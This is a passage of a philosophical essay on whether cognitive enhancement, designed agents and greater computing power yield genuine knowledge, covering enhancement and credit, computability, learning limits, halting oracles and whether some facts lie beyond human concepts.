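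Help from other people is a harder test, this time for the achievement account. Carter and Pritchard accept that a visitor who asks a passer-by the way to a landmark can come to know where it is, although most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. A woman with a radio implant that let her question a panel of experts she had good reason to trust would gain a great deal of knowledge but, by the same reasoning, very little achievement. If she wanted to know whether a lump was cancerous, she would value the implant and care little about who deserved the credit.

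### Whether help takes away the credit

Several critics think enhancement spoils success. Leon Kass worries that drugs which remove the need for effort will make achievements trivial. Michael Sandel says our admiration shifts from the athlete to his pharmacist as drugs play a larger role in the athlete's success. John Harris values the freedom to fail. Carter and Pritchard illustrate the worry with the example of winning a computer game by using a cheat code that removes all the obstacles.

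The complaint that enhanced success is too easy is different from the complaint that it is not the agent's own. Ease doesn't prevent knowledge. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining, even though seeing it takes no effort.

Ease may still make a success less valuable, but many enhancements leave the task difficult. In one of Carter and Pritchard's examples, Moddy takes modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy that also helps healthy people concentrate. She stays alert a little longer than usual and solves a mathematical problem that she would otherwise have given up on. An unskilled person who took the same drug would not have solved it. Moddy may also go on to harder problems, as people often do when the old ones become easy.

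The complaint about credit bears more directly on knowledge. Ernest Sosa holds that a person knows something when the truth of her belief manifests her competence, as a good archer's hit manifests her skill. He says that the cyclist Lance Armstrong and the baseball player Alex Rodriguez had dispositions to succeed that were no longer competences once drugs had enhanced them. Carter, in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, points out that if we apply this to thinking, nobody could know anything they worked out using modafinil. That is hard to believe. But if it makes no difference where a disposition comes from, we may have to say that people know things even when a drug is entirely responsible for their getting the answer right.

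Carter illustrates this with an imaginary pill, Euler-Pro, which fills the memory with advanced mathematics and greatly increases mathematical skill. Aaron, an average student, takes one and within five minutes proves a famous formula connecting the Riemann zeta function with the prime numbers. Carter doubts that Aaron deserves the credit, even though he chose to take the pill.

Carter shows that choosing an enhancement is not enough by describing Norman, who accepts a pill from an angel. The pill will give him a true belief about where the American president is whenever he wonders, but it will also make him forget the angel. The next day he believes that the president is in Boston and has no idea why. Although Norman agreed to this, it would still be irresponsible of him to keep that belief.

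Carter thinks the same goes for Aaron, but Aaron has a proof and presumably understands each line of it, whereas Norman has nothing to support his belief. We might refuse Aaron a prize for his five minutes' work and still accept that he knows the formula is true.

### Making an addition part of the agent

Many philosophers who want to count Moddy's success as her own, but not Norman's, appeal to cognitive integration. On this view, a drug or device doesn't take the credit away from an agent if it has become part of the agent's cognitive character, meaning the stable set of abilities with which the agent forms beliefs. Carter discusses several proposed conditions, and Gordon and Dunn (2021), in *Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement and Cheapened Achievement*, list some that overlap with them:

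- Access: the addition is available much as the agent's natural faculties are.
- Trust: the agent normally accepts what it delivers without scrutiny.
- Ownership: the agent has respectable grounds for thinking it reliable.
- Sensitivity: the agent would notice the ways in which it can go wrong.

People can trust their eyes and still be sensitive to faults in them, though the two may seem to conflict. They don't check each thing they see, yet they notice when they start to see double.

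Truetemp's device is always available and he trusts it completely, but he has no grounds for thinking it reliable and would not notice a fault. Suppose he then finds out about the device and starts to compare his thoughts with ordinary thermometers. Carter thinks this "enlightened" Truetemp can take ownership of his beliefs. Duncan Pritchard says much the same about a man whose brain lesion gives him true mathematical beliefs. He thinks these beliefs become knowledge once the man has read about such lesions in medical journals and established that he has one.

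Both verdicts are plausible, but integration may not explain them. The enlightened Truetemp can reason that he has just thought of 19 degrees, that such thoughts are nearly always right, and that it is therefore probably 19 degrees. Anyone reading a wall thermometer can reason the same way. If this is how he knows the temperature, then learning about the implant has given him a good instrument, and we need not say the implant has become part of him.

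In Clark and Chalmers's paper *The Extended Mind* (1998), Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook and sets off for 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with a good memory believes it before recalling it.

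Otto meets the conditions about as well as that woman does. The notebook is always with him, he trusts it, and he has grounds to trust it because he made the entries himself. A prankster who imitated his handwriting could fool him, but people can also have false memories without noticing. It doesn't follow that the notebook does any of the knowing. *Knower at Risk*, which considers how people can remain responsible for artificially enhanced thinking, argues against treating a person and an artefact as one extended subject of knowledge.

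Unlike the implant and the notebook, a memory drug supplies no beliefs. Donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, slows the breakdown of a chemical that carries messages between nerve cells. A patient who remembers her sister's birthday thanks to the drug still learned the date in the ordinary way. Carter observes that the drug mostly prevents changes in how the patient thinks, so she has little to integrate.

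Suppose a healthy man takes a drug that makes his memories much more vivid. At first he can't tell whether the vividness is a sign of accuracy, and he may trust his memory too much. After some months of comparing his memories with his diary and photographs, he can tell. The drug's effect may be the same throughout, but he isn't in a position to claim its output as his own knowledge until he has made these comparisons.

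On Carter's account, this kind of appreciation is what matters, not whether the drug is a treatment or an enhancement. Xanax can help anxious people concentrate, but it can also damage their memory, and people often deny that their memory is failing. So a treatment that works as intended could leave a patient less in charge of her beliefs than a well-informed user of modafinil.

Gordon and Dunn accept the case for integration but think that achieving it can be dangerous. The conditions take time to meet, and the obvious way to meet them is to take the drug regularly. Regular use of stimulants such as Adderall and Ritalin brings a risk of dependence, and as the brain adapts, users need larger doses for the same effect. (The risk with modafinil is generally thought to be lower, although some research disputes this.) People may therefore have to choose between using a drug safely and having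 successes that are fully their own. The dilemma is most serious for the trust condition, which depends on habit. It is less serious for knowing what the drug does and when it fails, which someone can learn by taking a pill once a month for five years.

Another proposed condition is feedback. Orestis Palermos holds that an addition becomes part of an agent's cognitive system when the two continually affect each other. Norman's pill fails this condition because nothing he thinks or does affects it. But feedback can't be enough by itself. Suppose the unenlightened Truetemp thinks that it is 12 degrees and turns up the heating. The room gets warmer, the sensor registers the change and his next thought is different. He and his implant now continually affect each other, but he understands no more about it than before. *Knower at Risk* rejects the condition altogether.

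An example from Michael Lynch raises a separate difficulty about ownership. He imagines a society whose members have had something like a smartphone wired into their brains for generations. They can look up anything by thought alone, until a disaster destroys the network and leaves them helpless. Carter thinks these people don't own their beliefs even while the network is working, because their other ways of finding things out have withered and they can't check the network without relying on it.

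But nobody can check human perception and memory as a whole without using perception and memory. If this inability deprives Lynch's people of knowledge, it seems to deprive everyone else too. Requiring only that people be able to test one faculty against another would avoid this result. Sighted people can touch what they see, and Carter accepts that users of the network could own its answers if they kept up other ways of checking them.

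### Beliefs that someone else installs

Integration might also be imposed from outside. In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), Carter describes a device that reorganises Truetemp's whole way of thinking. His temperature beliefs fit with his other habits of forming and assessing beliefs, but only because the device controls those habits too. Carter denies that this Truetemp knows the temperature, and concludes that knowledge requires autonomy as well as truth and justification.

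Carter gives a simpler example in which two women, Ann and Beth, both correctly believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read it in a book. Scientists brainwashed Beth until all her thoughts about Roman history were the same as Ann's. He thinks that only Ann knows who the scribe was, even though nothing in the women's present states of mind distinguishes them.

On his definition, a belief fails to be autonomous if two things are true of it:

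- The agent acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences.
- As a result, she can't easily give it up.

Under the second clause, a belief that wasn't autonomous at first can become autonomous later. If Truetemp gains the power to drop his temperature beliefs, examines them freely, finds that their source is reliable and decides to keep them, they become autonomous. Consenting to the operation is not enough to make them so.

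Sylvan replies that a separate condition is unnecessary. If a process bypassed Beth's competence, the truth of her belief doesn't manifest that competence, so Sosa's account already denies that she knows. Sylvan also doubts the verdict on Beth. If she is like Ann in every mental respect, she now holds the belief in the same rational way that Ann does, and the brainwashing may be just an odd fact about how she came to do so. People owe many of their beliefs to accidents of upbringing, and those beliefs can still be knowledge.

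The example also doesn't say whether Ann remembers reading the book. If she does, Beth must seem to remember reading it too, and her memory is false. Many philosophers would consider that reason enough to deny that Beth knows the name, without appealing to autonomy. If both women have forgotten where they learned the name, as most people would, it is much less obvious that Ann knows and Beth doesn't.

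Tweedt, in a review also called *Autonomous knowledge*, finds a problem in the definition. The device that reorganised Truetemp's thinking could also let him give up a belief when he met strong evidence against it. His beliefs would then count as autonomous, although Carter says they are not. Tweedt recommends dropping the clause about giving up beliefs. But without that clause, a belief that began in manipulation could apparently never become autonomous, however carefully the person later examined it.

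### Agents that are designed

Truetemp, Aaron and Beth all had minds before anyone interfered with them. Suppose instead that engineers build an agent with a temperature sense from the start. A simple reliabilist would say that this makes no difference, and that the agent knows the temperature if its sense is reliable.

The knowledge and achievement accounts define enhancement as an improvement on a starting point, so they don't apply until someone upgrades the agent. We can still ask whether the agent's successes are due to its own ability or to its makers. Gordon and Dunn note that human abilities also have outside causes, including luck at birth. They follow John Greco, who credits a success to an agent when the agent's ability is the most salient part of the explanation. Salience depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why one agent got the temperature right when its neighbour got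 it wrong, the obvious explanation is its better temperature sense, but if every agent of that model gets it right, the obvious explanation is how the factory made them.

Integration is easier in one way for a designed agent, because its temperature sense was never foreign to it. But on its first day it may have no grounds for thinking the sense reliable. Tweedt reports that Carter treats innate faculties alike whether they are natural or implanted, because their owners have time to learn when the faculties go wrong. An agent that starts work fully formed has not had that time. We could say that it knows nothing until it has tested itself, or we could excuse it from testing the faculties it began with. If we excuse it, we would also have to excuse a Truetemp who received his implant before birth.

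The autonomy condition gives its strangest result for facts that the engineers store in the agent before they switch it on. Suppose they store the fact that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. The agent had no competences to bypass at the time, so on a literal reading of Carter's definition the belief is autonomous. Beth's belief was not, although she acquired it in much the same way. Carter could extend the definition to cover competences that the agent would have later, so that the stored belief would not be autonomous if the agent couldn't easily give it up. Whether the agent could know the scribe's name would then depend on whether the engineers had left it able to revise that belief easily.

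## Faster reasoning, more memory and stronger computation

The engineers could give their agent a faster processor or a larger memory instead of storing another fact in it. The agent would have the same evidence but could work out more from it.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could greatly exceed human minds. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", a definition quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system in many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that such a mind can do intellectual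 tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

Extra minds help most when a task splits into parts. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, since it can try the members' different approaches one after another. This assumes it has enough memory to keep track of them.

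Bostrom holds that the three forms have different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. Indirect reach is broader than R(A, r), the reach of a single architecture, because it also includes what the agent's successors could do.

Speed by itself only gives an agent more time. A mind that runs a thousand times faster can do in a day what would otherwise take it about three years, so its gain is an extension. An improvement in quality looks more like new access, but there is an argument from the theory of computing that it too comes down to time and storage.

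### What a universal computer can do

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, follows a fixed list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. We can number all possible Turing machines. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that a universal machine takes a number i and an input x, recovers the instructions of machine i, and carries them out on x. A single fixed machine can therefore compute anything that any Turing machine can. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, that includes anything a step-by-step procedure can compute.

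Given enough time and paper, a clerk with a pencil can carry out any computation that a universal machine can. If a quality superintelligence is a program running on a computer, a clerk given that program and the same data could follow the instructions one at a time and write down the same answer. Humans could already reach that answer with a very large stock of resources, so it is an extension.

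Having paper to write on matters as much as having time to think. A doorkeeper who can count only to a thousand in his head needs a tally sheet to tell whether everyone who entered a stadium has left, however long he thinks about it.

The argument also depends on the clerk being accurate enough. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) claims that people cannot emulate some computer algorithms, although computers can run any algorithm that a person uses. This is true in practice. A clerk who makes one mistake in every thousand steps has almost no chance of finishing a million steps correctly. But if he does each step seven times and takes the majority result, and his mistakes are independent, he will get fewer than one step in ten billion wrong. Carelessness then slows him down but does not limit what he can compute. Misunderstanding a rule is more serious, because he will make the same mistake all seven times.

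A further assumption is that the superior mind works by computation. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that even human mathematicians' minds do not work this way, because mathematicians can see that a system of rules is consistent when a computer following those rules could never prove it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) questions this argument, pointing out that mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before and that the argument would not apply to a computer allowed to make mistakes as people do.

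Even if the argument works, the clerk needs someone to give him the program. A person who owned the fastest possible universal computer would still have to work out what to run on it. Trying every possible program in turn would help only if she could recognise a good answer. And no program can replace missing data, as the example of the eye with one type of cone showed.

### Whether the clerk understands

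The clerk may understand nothing of what he is doing. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The clerk could likewise write out a proof without knowing which theorem it proved. If we taught him to read the notation, he could check each line and still not know why anyone would have thought of it.

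Some of Searle's critics argue that it matters how the replies are produced. Aaronson describes a table that lists a reply to every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to hold any such conversation. Few people would say that looking up entries in it amounts to understanding. A program small enough to run on a real computer could not store all those replies. To explain how it managed without them, we would presumably have to say that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason.

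Aaronson finds this reply interesting but declines to endorse it as a test of whether something has a mind. Even if the reply is correct, it credits understanding to the whole process the clerk carries out, and the clerk himself understands no more than before. Universality shows only that he could produce the answers, so anyone who uses it to argue that no theory lies beyond human understanding needs a further argument.

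### Why a better method can matter more than speed

The clerk might also need longer than the universe will last. Aaronson thinks some differences in quantity are so vast that we should treat them as differences in kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any setting of 100 on–off switches meets a long list of requirements. Each switch doubles the number of settings, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The table shows how long two machines, one a thousand times faster than the other, would take to check every setting.

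| Switches | Time at 10¹⁸ settings a second | Time at 10²¹ settings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 100 | 40,000 years | 40 years |
| 110 | 41 million years | 41,000 years |
| 200 | 5 × 10³⁴ years | 5 × 10³¹ years |

In the time the slower machine takes to handle 100 switches, the faster one can handle only about 110. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in computing per dollar at a factor of about 1.5 a year for the past six decades. Sixty years at that rate gives about 37 billion times as much computing for the same money, enough for 35 more switches.

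Now suppose every requirement has the form "an odd number of these switches must be on" or "an even number of these switches must be on". The engineer can combine the requirements to eliminate one switch at a time, as schoolchildren do with simultaneous equations. With about as many requirements as switches, this takes at most about a million simple steps for 100 switches and eight million for 200. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each step, day and night, would solve the 100-switch problem in under four months, while the machine that checks 10¹⁸ settings a second would need up to 40,000 years.

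Sometimes the better method depends on noticing a pattern. Aaronson gives the example of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no two sharing. Anyone who compares the two numbers can see that this is impossible. But when the problem is written as a long formula of yes-or-no variables, standard programs for solving such formulas try one arrangement after another. Large classes of these programs provably need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Aaronson doesn't conclude that people have a power computers lack, because a more sophisticated program might also detect such patterns.

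Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows like 2ⁿ. The distinction is rough, since a method that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient but be useless, but Aaronson reports that it usually matches what works in practice.

Nobody knows an efficient method for arbitrary requirements on the switches. The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts think that some problems in NP have no efficient method, but nobody has proved it, so the 40,000 years is how long one method takes, and a faster one may exist. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow the best method must be. If one of these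 refutations were correct, there would be faster methods than most experts expect, though they might still not be efficient.

A finished mathematical proof is quick to check but can be very hard to find. The logician Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that a computer could search for a proof of up to n symbols by trying every string up to that length. That is infeasible for n = 1,000. He wrote that an efficient method would let machines replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Because checking is quick, a slow agent can often test the work of a much faster one, sometimes by questioning it in what computer scientists call an interactive proof.

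### Knowing how to answer in time

Most people who can multiply can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer has the same content. Robert Stalnaker used this example to show how hard it is to say what someone knows independently of the questions we ask them.

Aaronson proposes that much of what we call knowledge consists of having a method for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Knowing Spanish, for example, means being able to deal with countless sentences, including new ones. Someone can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factorising, which explains the case of 1,591. He explains "known" primes in a similar way. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, but we would not say that anyone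 knew it, because nobody had an efficient method, proven to work, for finding its digits.

This approach avoids the logical omniscience of Hintikka's model. An agent that can quickly compute two functions can plausibly also quickly compute one of them on the result of the other, because if each takes an efficient number of steps, so does the combination. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave a short list of such principles and showed that they yield exactly the functions that can be computed efficiently. An agent can therefore combine its abilities in all these ways and still be unable to compute most functions.

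Aaronson has to talk about families of questions because single questions are too easy. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer instantly, even if nobody knows which one does.

An agent's feasible reach is R(A, r) with r limited to a budget the agent could really have. For problems like the 100 switches, faster hardware barely enlarges that reach, while a better method can enlarge it enormously. The gain is still an extension, because people can learn methods. Much of what Bostrom calls quality may consist of better methods, and if so, it is an extension that no realistic increase in speed could have produced.

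### Learning from examples

Learning has limits that neither speed nor better methods can remove. E. Mark Gold described one in the 1960s. In his model, a language is a set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. A learner sees members of the language one at a time, in any order and with repetitions, and eventually sees every member. After each example, it guesses what the language is. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it reaches a correct description and never changes it, even if it doesn't know that it has finished.

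We can use whole numbers instead of sentences. Suppose the learner knows that the language is one of these:

- {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, with one set for each whole number
- the set of all the whole numbers from 1 upwards

No learner can identify every language in this class from examples of its members. Suppose one could. If it were shown the number 1 repeatedly, it would eventually have to guess {1}, because 1 might be the language's only member. If it were then shown 2 repeatedly, it would eventually guess {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3} after enough 3s, and so on forever. The learner would see every whole number, so the right answer would be the infinite set, but it would change its guess infinitely often and never settle on that answer.

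A learner that always guesses the smallest set will be right about all the finite sets and wrong about the infinite one. A learner that always guesses the infinite set will be right only about that set. The argument does not depend on how the learner thinks, so a perfect reasoner would fail as well.

A different kind of evidence solves the problem. Suppose a teacher goes through the numbers and says whether each one belongs to the language. The learner can guess the infinite set until the teacher rejects a number, and from then on guess the set that stops just before the smallest number rejected so far. This strategy always succeeds. The learner needed better data, so its gain is an extension.

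### Why there is no best computable learner

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that applies even when the data are complete. He directed it at Rudolf Carnap, who had hoped to find formal rules for learning from experience. Putnam thought such rules should eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to follow them. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no learner can meet both conditions.

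Suppose a learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. We can generate a sequence it always gets wrong by running the learner's own program and choosing the digit it doesn't predict. For example, take a learner that starts by predicting 0 and then predicts that each digit will be the same as the last. It predicts 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts another 1, so the next digit is 0. It predicts another 0, so the next is 1. It gets every digit of 1, 0, 1, 0 … wrong, although the pattern is easy to spot.

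Using credences doesn't help the learner. If it gives a credence to each possible digit, we make the next digit one with a credence of at most 0.5. The learner's logarithmic penalty is then at least 0.69 for every digit, so the total grows without limit. Another program that generated the sequence would have no penalty.

We can repair the simple learner by having it predict 1, 0, 1, 0 … for as long as the digits fit, and go back to its old rule at the first misfit. It now learns the alternating sequence. It also still learns everything it learned before, because any other sequence must depart from the alternating one at some point. But the repaired learner has a sequence of its own that defeats it, which turns out to be 0, 1, 0, 1 … The same repair works for any computable learner, so each of them has a strictly better rival and there is no best one. (The no-free-lunch theorems are a different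 result, about how learners compare when we average over all possible patterns.)

If we don't require that a computer can run it, there is in one sense a best learner. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that averages the credences of all computable predictors, starting with some weight on each and shifting weight towards those that do well. If a predictor starts with weight w, the average's total logarithmic penalty can never exceed that predictor's by more than −ln w, however long the sequence. For a weight of one in a thousand, this limit is 6.9, about the penalty for giving even odds on ten tosses of a coin.

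Solomonoff also proposed versions that a computer can approximate more and more closely, though nobody can tell how close any particular approximation is. Sterkenburg thinks this makes them much less useful than they sound. Anyone who wants a prediction has to decide when to stop improving the approximation. If a computer can follow the stopping rule, the method as a whole is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

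### Powerful learners have to be complex

The repaired learner needed a longer program than the original. Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that some increase in length is unavoidable. He measures the complexity of a learner or a sequence by the length of the shortest program for it. Suppose the shortest program for a learner is k bits long. Adding a short instruction to reverse each prediction turns it into a program that generates the sequence that defeats the learner. This program is at most k + c bits long, where c is a fixed number. If the learner can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits generates, then the sequence that defeats it must need a program of more than n bits. So k + c is greater than n, and the learner's program must be more than n − c bits long.

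Legg also shows that a learner only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It runs every program of up to n bits and predicts the next digit from one that has matched the digits so far. Some of those programs stop producing digits, so the learner needs the number of programs that keep producing them forever, which its designer has to build in.

A simple learner can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s. Legg also proves that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, once n is large enough. Sequences that require complex learners are therefore very slow to compute, and we may never encounter one. But the short program is also very slow. To predict the digit after the first hundred, it runs all programs of up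 to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg's proof that simple learners exist is therefore little help in finding one that is also fast.

There is also a limit to finding powerful learners by proof. Above some level of complexity, a consistent system of axioms that can express the claim cannot prove, for any particular learner, that it can learn all sequences up to that level, even though such learners exist. Legg estimates that this happens at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems, and expects that the development of very general learners will have to become mainly experimental. Caro (2021) proves a related result in *Undecidability of Learnability*, that no general procedure can decide whether a proposed machine-learning model can learn.

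### Three agents and the halting problem

Caro's proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Some cases are easy, but solving others would settle famous unsolved problems in mathematics. For example, a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

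No program can solve the halting problem for all programs, and the proof uses the same trick as Putnam's. If a program called Judge could solve it, we could use Judge to write another program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and uses Judge to check whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If Judge's output is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the output is "never stops", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, either output is wrong, so Judge cannot exist.

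Three agents differ in how they can answer the question of whether a program ever stops. An ordinary computer has to give a final answer. A second machine may revise its answer, so it starts with "never stops", runs the program, and changes its answer if the program stops. The third agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any such question about ordinary programs in a single step.

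| Agent | If the program stops | If the program never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | Answers correctly once the program has stopped | Answers correctly only if it finds a proof, and for some programs it never will |
| Revising machine | Changes to the correct answer once the program has stopped | Correct from the start but never certain |
| Agent with an oracle | Correct and final answer at once | Correct and final answer at once |

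The revising machine changes its answer about each program at most once, and its final answer is always correct. But no computable rule can determine how long to wait before relying on the answer "never stops", because an ordinary computer could use that rule to solve the halting problem.

An ordinary computer can do everything the revising machine does, with the same hardware and the same program. The two differ only in what counts as having an answer, so moving from one to the other gives no new access to answers. The ordinary computer already had the revising machine's power if an answer only has to be right from some point onwards, and the revising machine has gained nothing if its user must eventually be able to rely on the answer as final.

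The logician Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that machines which revise their answers finitely often can eventually be right about exactly the same families of yes-or-no questions that a computer with a halting oracle can answer. The oracle's advantage is that its user can act on an answer immediately, because someone using a revising machine can never be sure that its current answer is final.

According to Ord's *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, the argument about Judge and Contrary does not rule out oracles, because it only shows that no type of machine can solve its own halting problem. A more powerful type could solve the problem for ordinary computers without contradiction, though nobody has built one. It still could not solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's argument also applies to learners with an oracle, so there is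 no best learner among them either.

The oracle's ability to answer every halting question is new access, because no amount of time or storage would give it to an ordinary computer. But the answer about any one program is an extension. Suppose a computer is told how many programs of up to 1,000 bits eventually stop, a number with about 300 digits. It can run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and then correctly answer that the rest never will. This would take unimaginably long, but the only help the computer needs is the number, which is just data. The same method works for any other length, though no finite amount of data would be enough for all lengths.

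Even this depends on which tools we allow. If the oracle were a device on a table, a person could read its answers as she reads a thermometer, and by the convention about tools she would have gained an extension. The oracle counts as new access only if we exclude oracles from the resources available to her. That seems reasonable when we are comparing powers of reasoning, because otherwise we could treat any superior agent as a tool and count its superiority as an extension.

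## Whether some facts lie beyond human concepts

A person with an oracle can ask it only the questions she can formulate. Several philosophers think there may be facts that no human could ever ask about, because the question would need concepts that human minds cannot form. An agent that grasped such a fact would have gained new access.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The comparison behind this idea goes back at least to Heraclitus, whom Walker quotes as writing that the wisest man would look like an ape beside a god. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel developed it into an argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. They could not conceive of some things that other adults can, including many truths of mathematics, and they would be wrong to infer that those things did not exist. Beings whose minds exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed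 theirs might conceive of things that we never could, and we would be just as wrong to deny that such things exist.

Nagel argues against the view that whatever exists must be "possibly conceivable by us". Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, takes "us" to cover anyone whose mental faculties are neither dramatically better nor dramatically worse than Nagel's own. "Possibly conceivable" is weaker than "conceivable now". A woman who has never seen or heard of snow may be unable to think of it falling, but someone could show her some and teach her the word, so falling snow is possibly conceivable by her.

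In the terms used here, Nagel's opponents hold that humans could grasp every fact with their existing architecture, given enough resources. Nagel replies that some facts might require new access. If a surgeon transformed a woman's mind so that she could grasp such a fact, she would no longer count as one of "us", so her success would not support his opponents' view.

The analogy makes it plausible that such facts could exist, but it cannot establish that any do. We know that the people in the example have a limit because we stipulated it, and we cannot learn whether we have one in the same way. The extraterrestrial anthropologists who judged curved space-time to be beyond human understanding also show how easily an observer can mistake a lack of resources for a limit of the mind.

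### Davidson on schemes that nobody could translate

Edward finds Nagel's case incomplete. The example of the nine-year-olds explains why it is natural to think that some facts might be beyond us, but Nagel's opponents already know that their view is unnatural and think they have a good reason to hold it. The best-known reason comes from Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973).

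Philosophers have often described conceptual schemes as systems of categories that give form to experience, and have supposed that two schemes might differ too much for anyone to translate between them. Davidson asks what could lead us to say that a group had a scheme that different from ours. Its members would have to make statements that were largely true but that we could not translate. He denies that we can understand what it is for a statement to be true if we cannot translate it.

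He relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each of its sentences, a statement like this one: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German sentence into our language, so we can't write such a statement for a sentence we can't translate.

Suppose explorers find creatures that emit patterned radio pulses. To treat the pulses as statements, the explorers must match at least some of them to circumstances, for example by finding that one pulse occurs only when a comet is near. If they can't match any, the pulses could as easily be a by-product of digestion as a language. In Lepore's *Conceptual schemes* (1998), this point leads to the strong conclusion that anyone who succeeds in interpreting a speaker must find the speaker's beliefs largely true and largely like their own.

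This argument works well against a wholly alien scheme, but much less well against one that overlaps with ours. Walker points out that translation can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. An adult can translate everything a five-year-old says, while the child lacks the words for much of what the adult says. Davidson mentions such asymmetries in a parenthesis and says he will neglect them. Suppose the explorers can translate most of the pulses, and the creatures always use the rest when preparing for an earthquake, which they never fail to predict. The explorers would then have good evidence that the untranslated pulses carry true information, though they could not say what it was. Davidson could reply that the explorers may not have finished translating, and the example doesn't rule that out. But the idea that they never will finish now seems to make sense, and he had denied that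 it did.

Walker adds that superior beings might not use a language at all. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. If those calls fall short of language, another species might communicate by something that is to language what language is to alarm calls. Davidson's argument would then apply only to what those beings said to us in a simpler form we could understand. This is possible, but nobody can describe such a "hyperlanguage" except by analogy, so it is hard to say how much we are assuming when we assume that one exists.

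Edward's own example suggests how Nagel and Davidson could both be right. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child knows every word of the explanation but never manages to follow it. There might likewise be truths that anyone could express in English but no human could understand. Davidson can therefore hold that we could translate every truth without holding that we could understand them all.

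It is hard to know what stops the child from following the longer checkmate. In a shorter restatement, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child can follow a checkmate in two moves, but the explanation of the longer one is too long. If so, a patient child with a notebook could list every possible reply and cross each one off, and the gain would be an extension. A case of new access would require a child whom no notebook could help, and it is much less clear that such a child would have all the concepts.

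### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Nagel doesn't need to name a fact that is beyond us, but the British philosopher Colin McGinn tries to. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he adopts Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He thinks the relation between consciousness and the brain is a mystery. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property.

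1. Some natural property of the brain, which we can call P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. People could form a concept of P only by introspection, or by perceiving the brain and working out what would explain what they perceive.
3. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences but not with how those experiences depend on the brain.
4. Perception presents the brain as matter arranged in space, and to explain what we perceive of it we need only more properties of the same general sort.
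5. So people cannot form a concept of P.
6. The mind-body problem therefore has an ordinary scientific solution that human beings will never find, though minds of another kind might find it easily.

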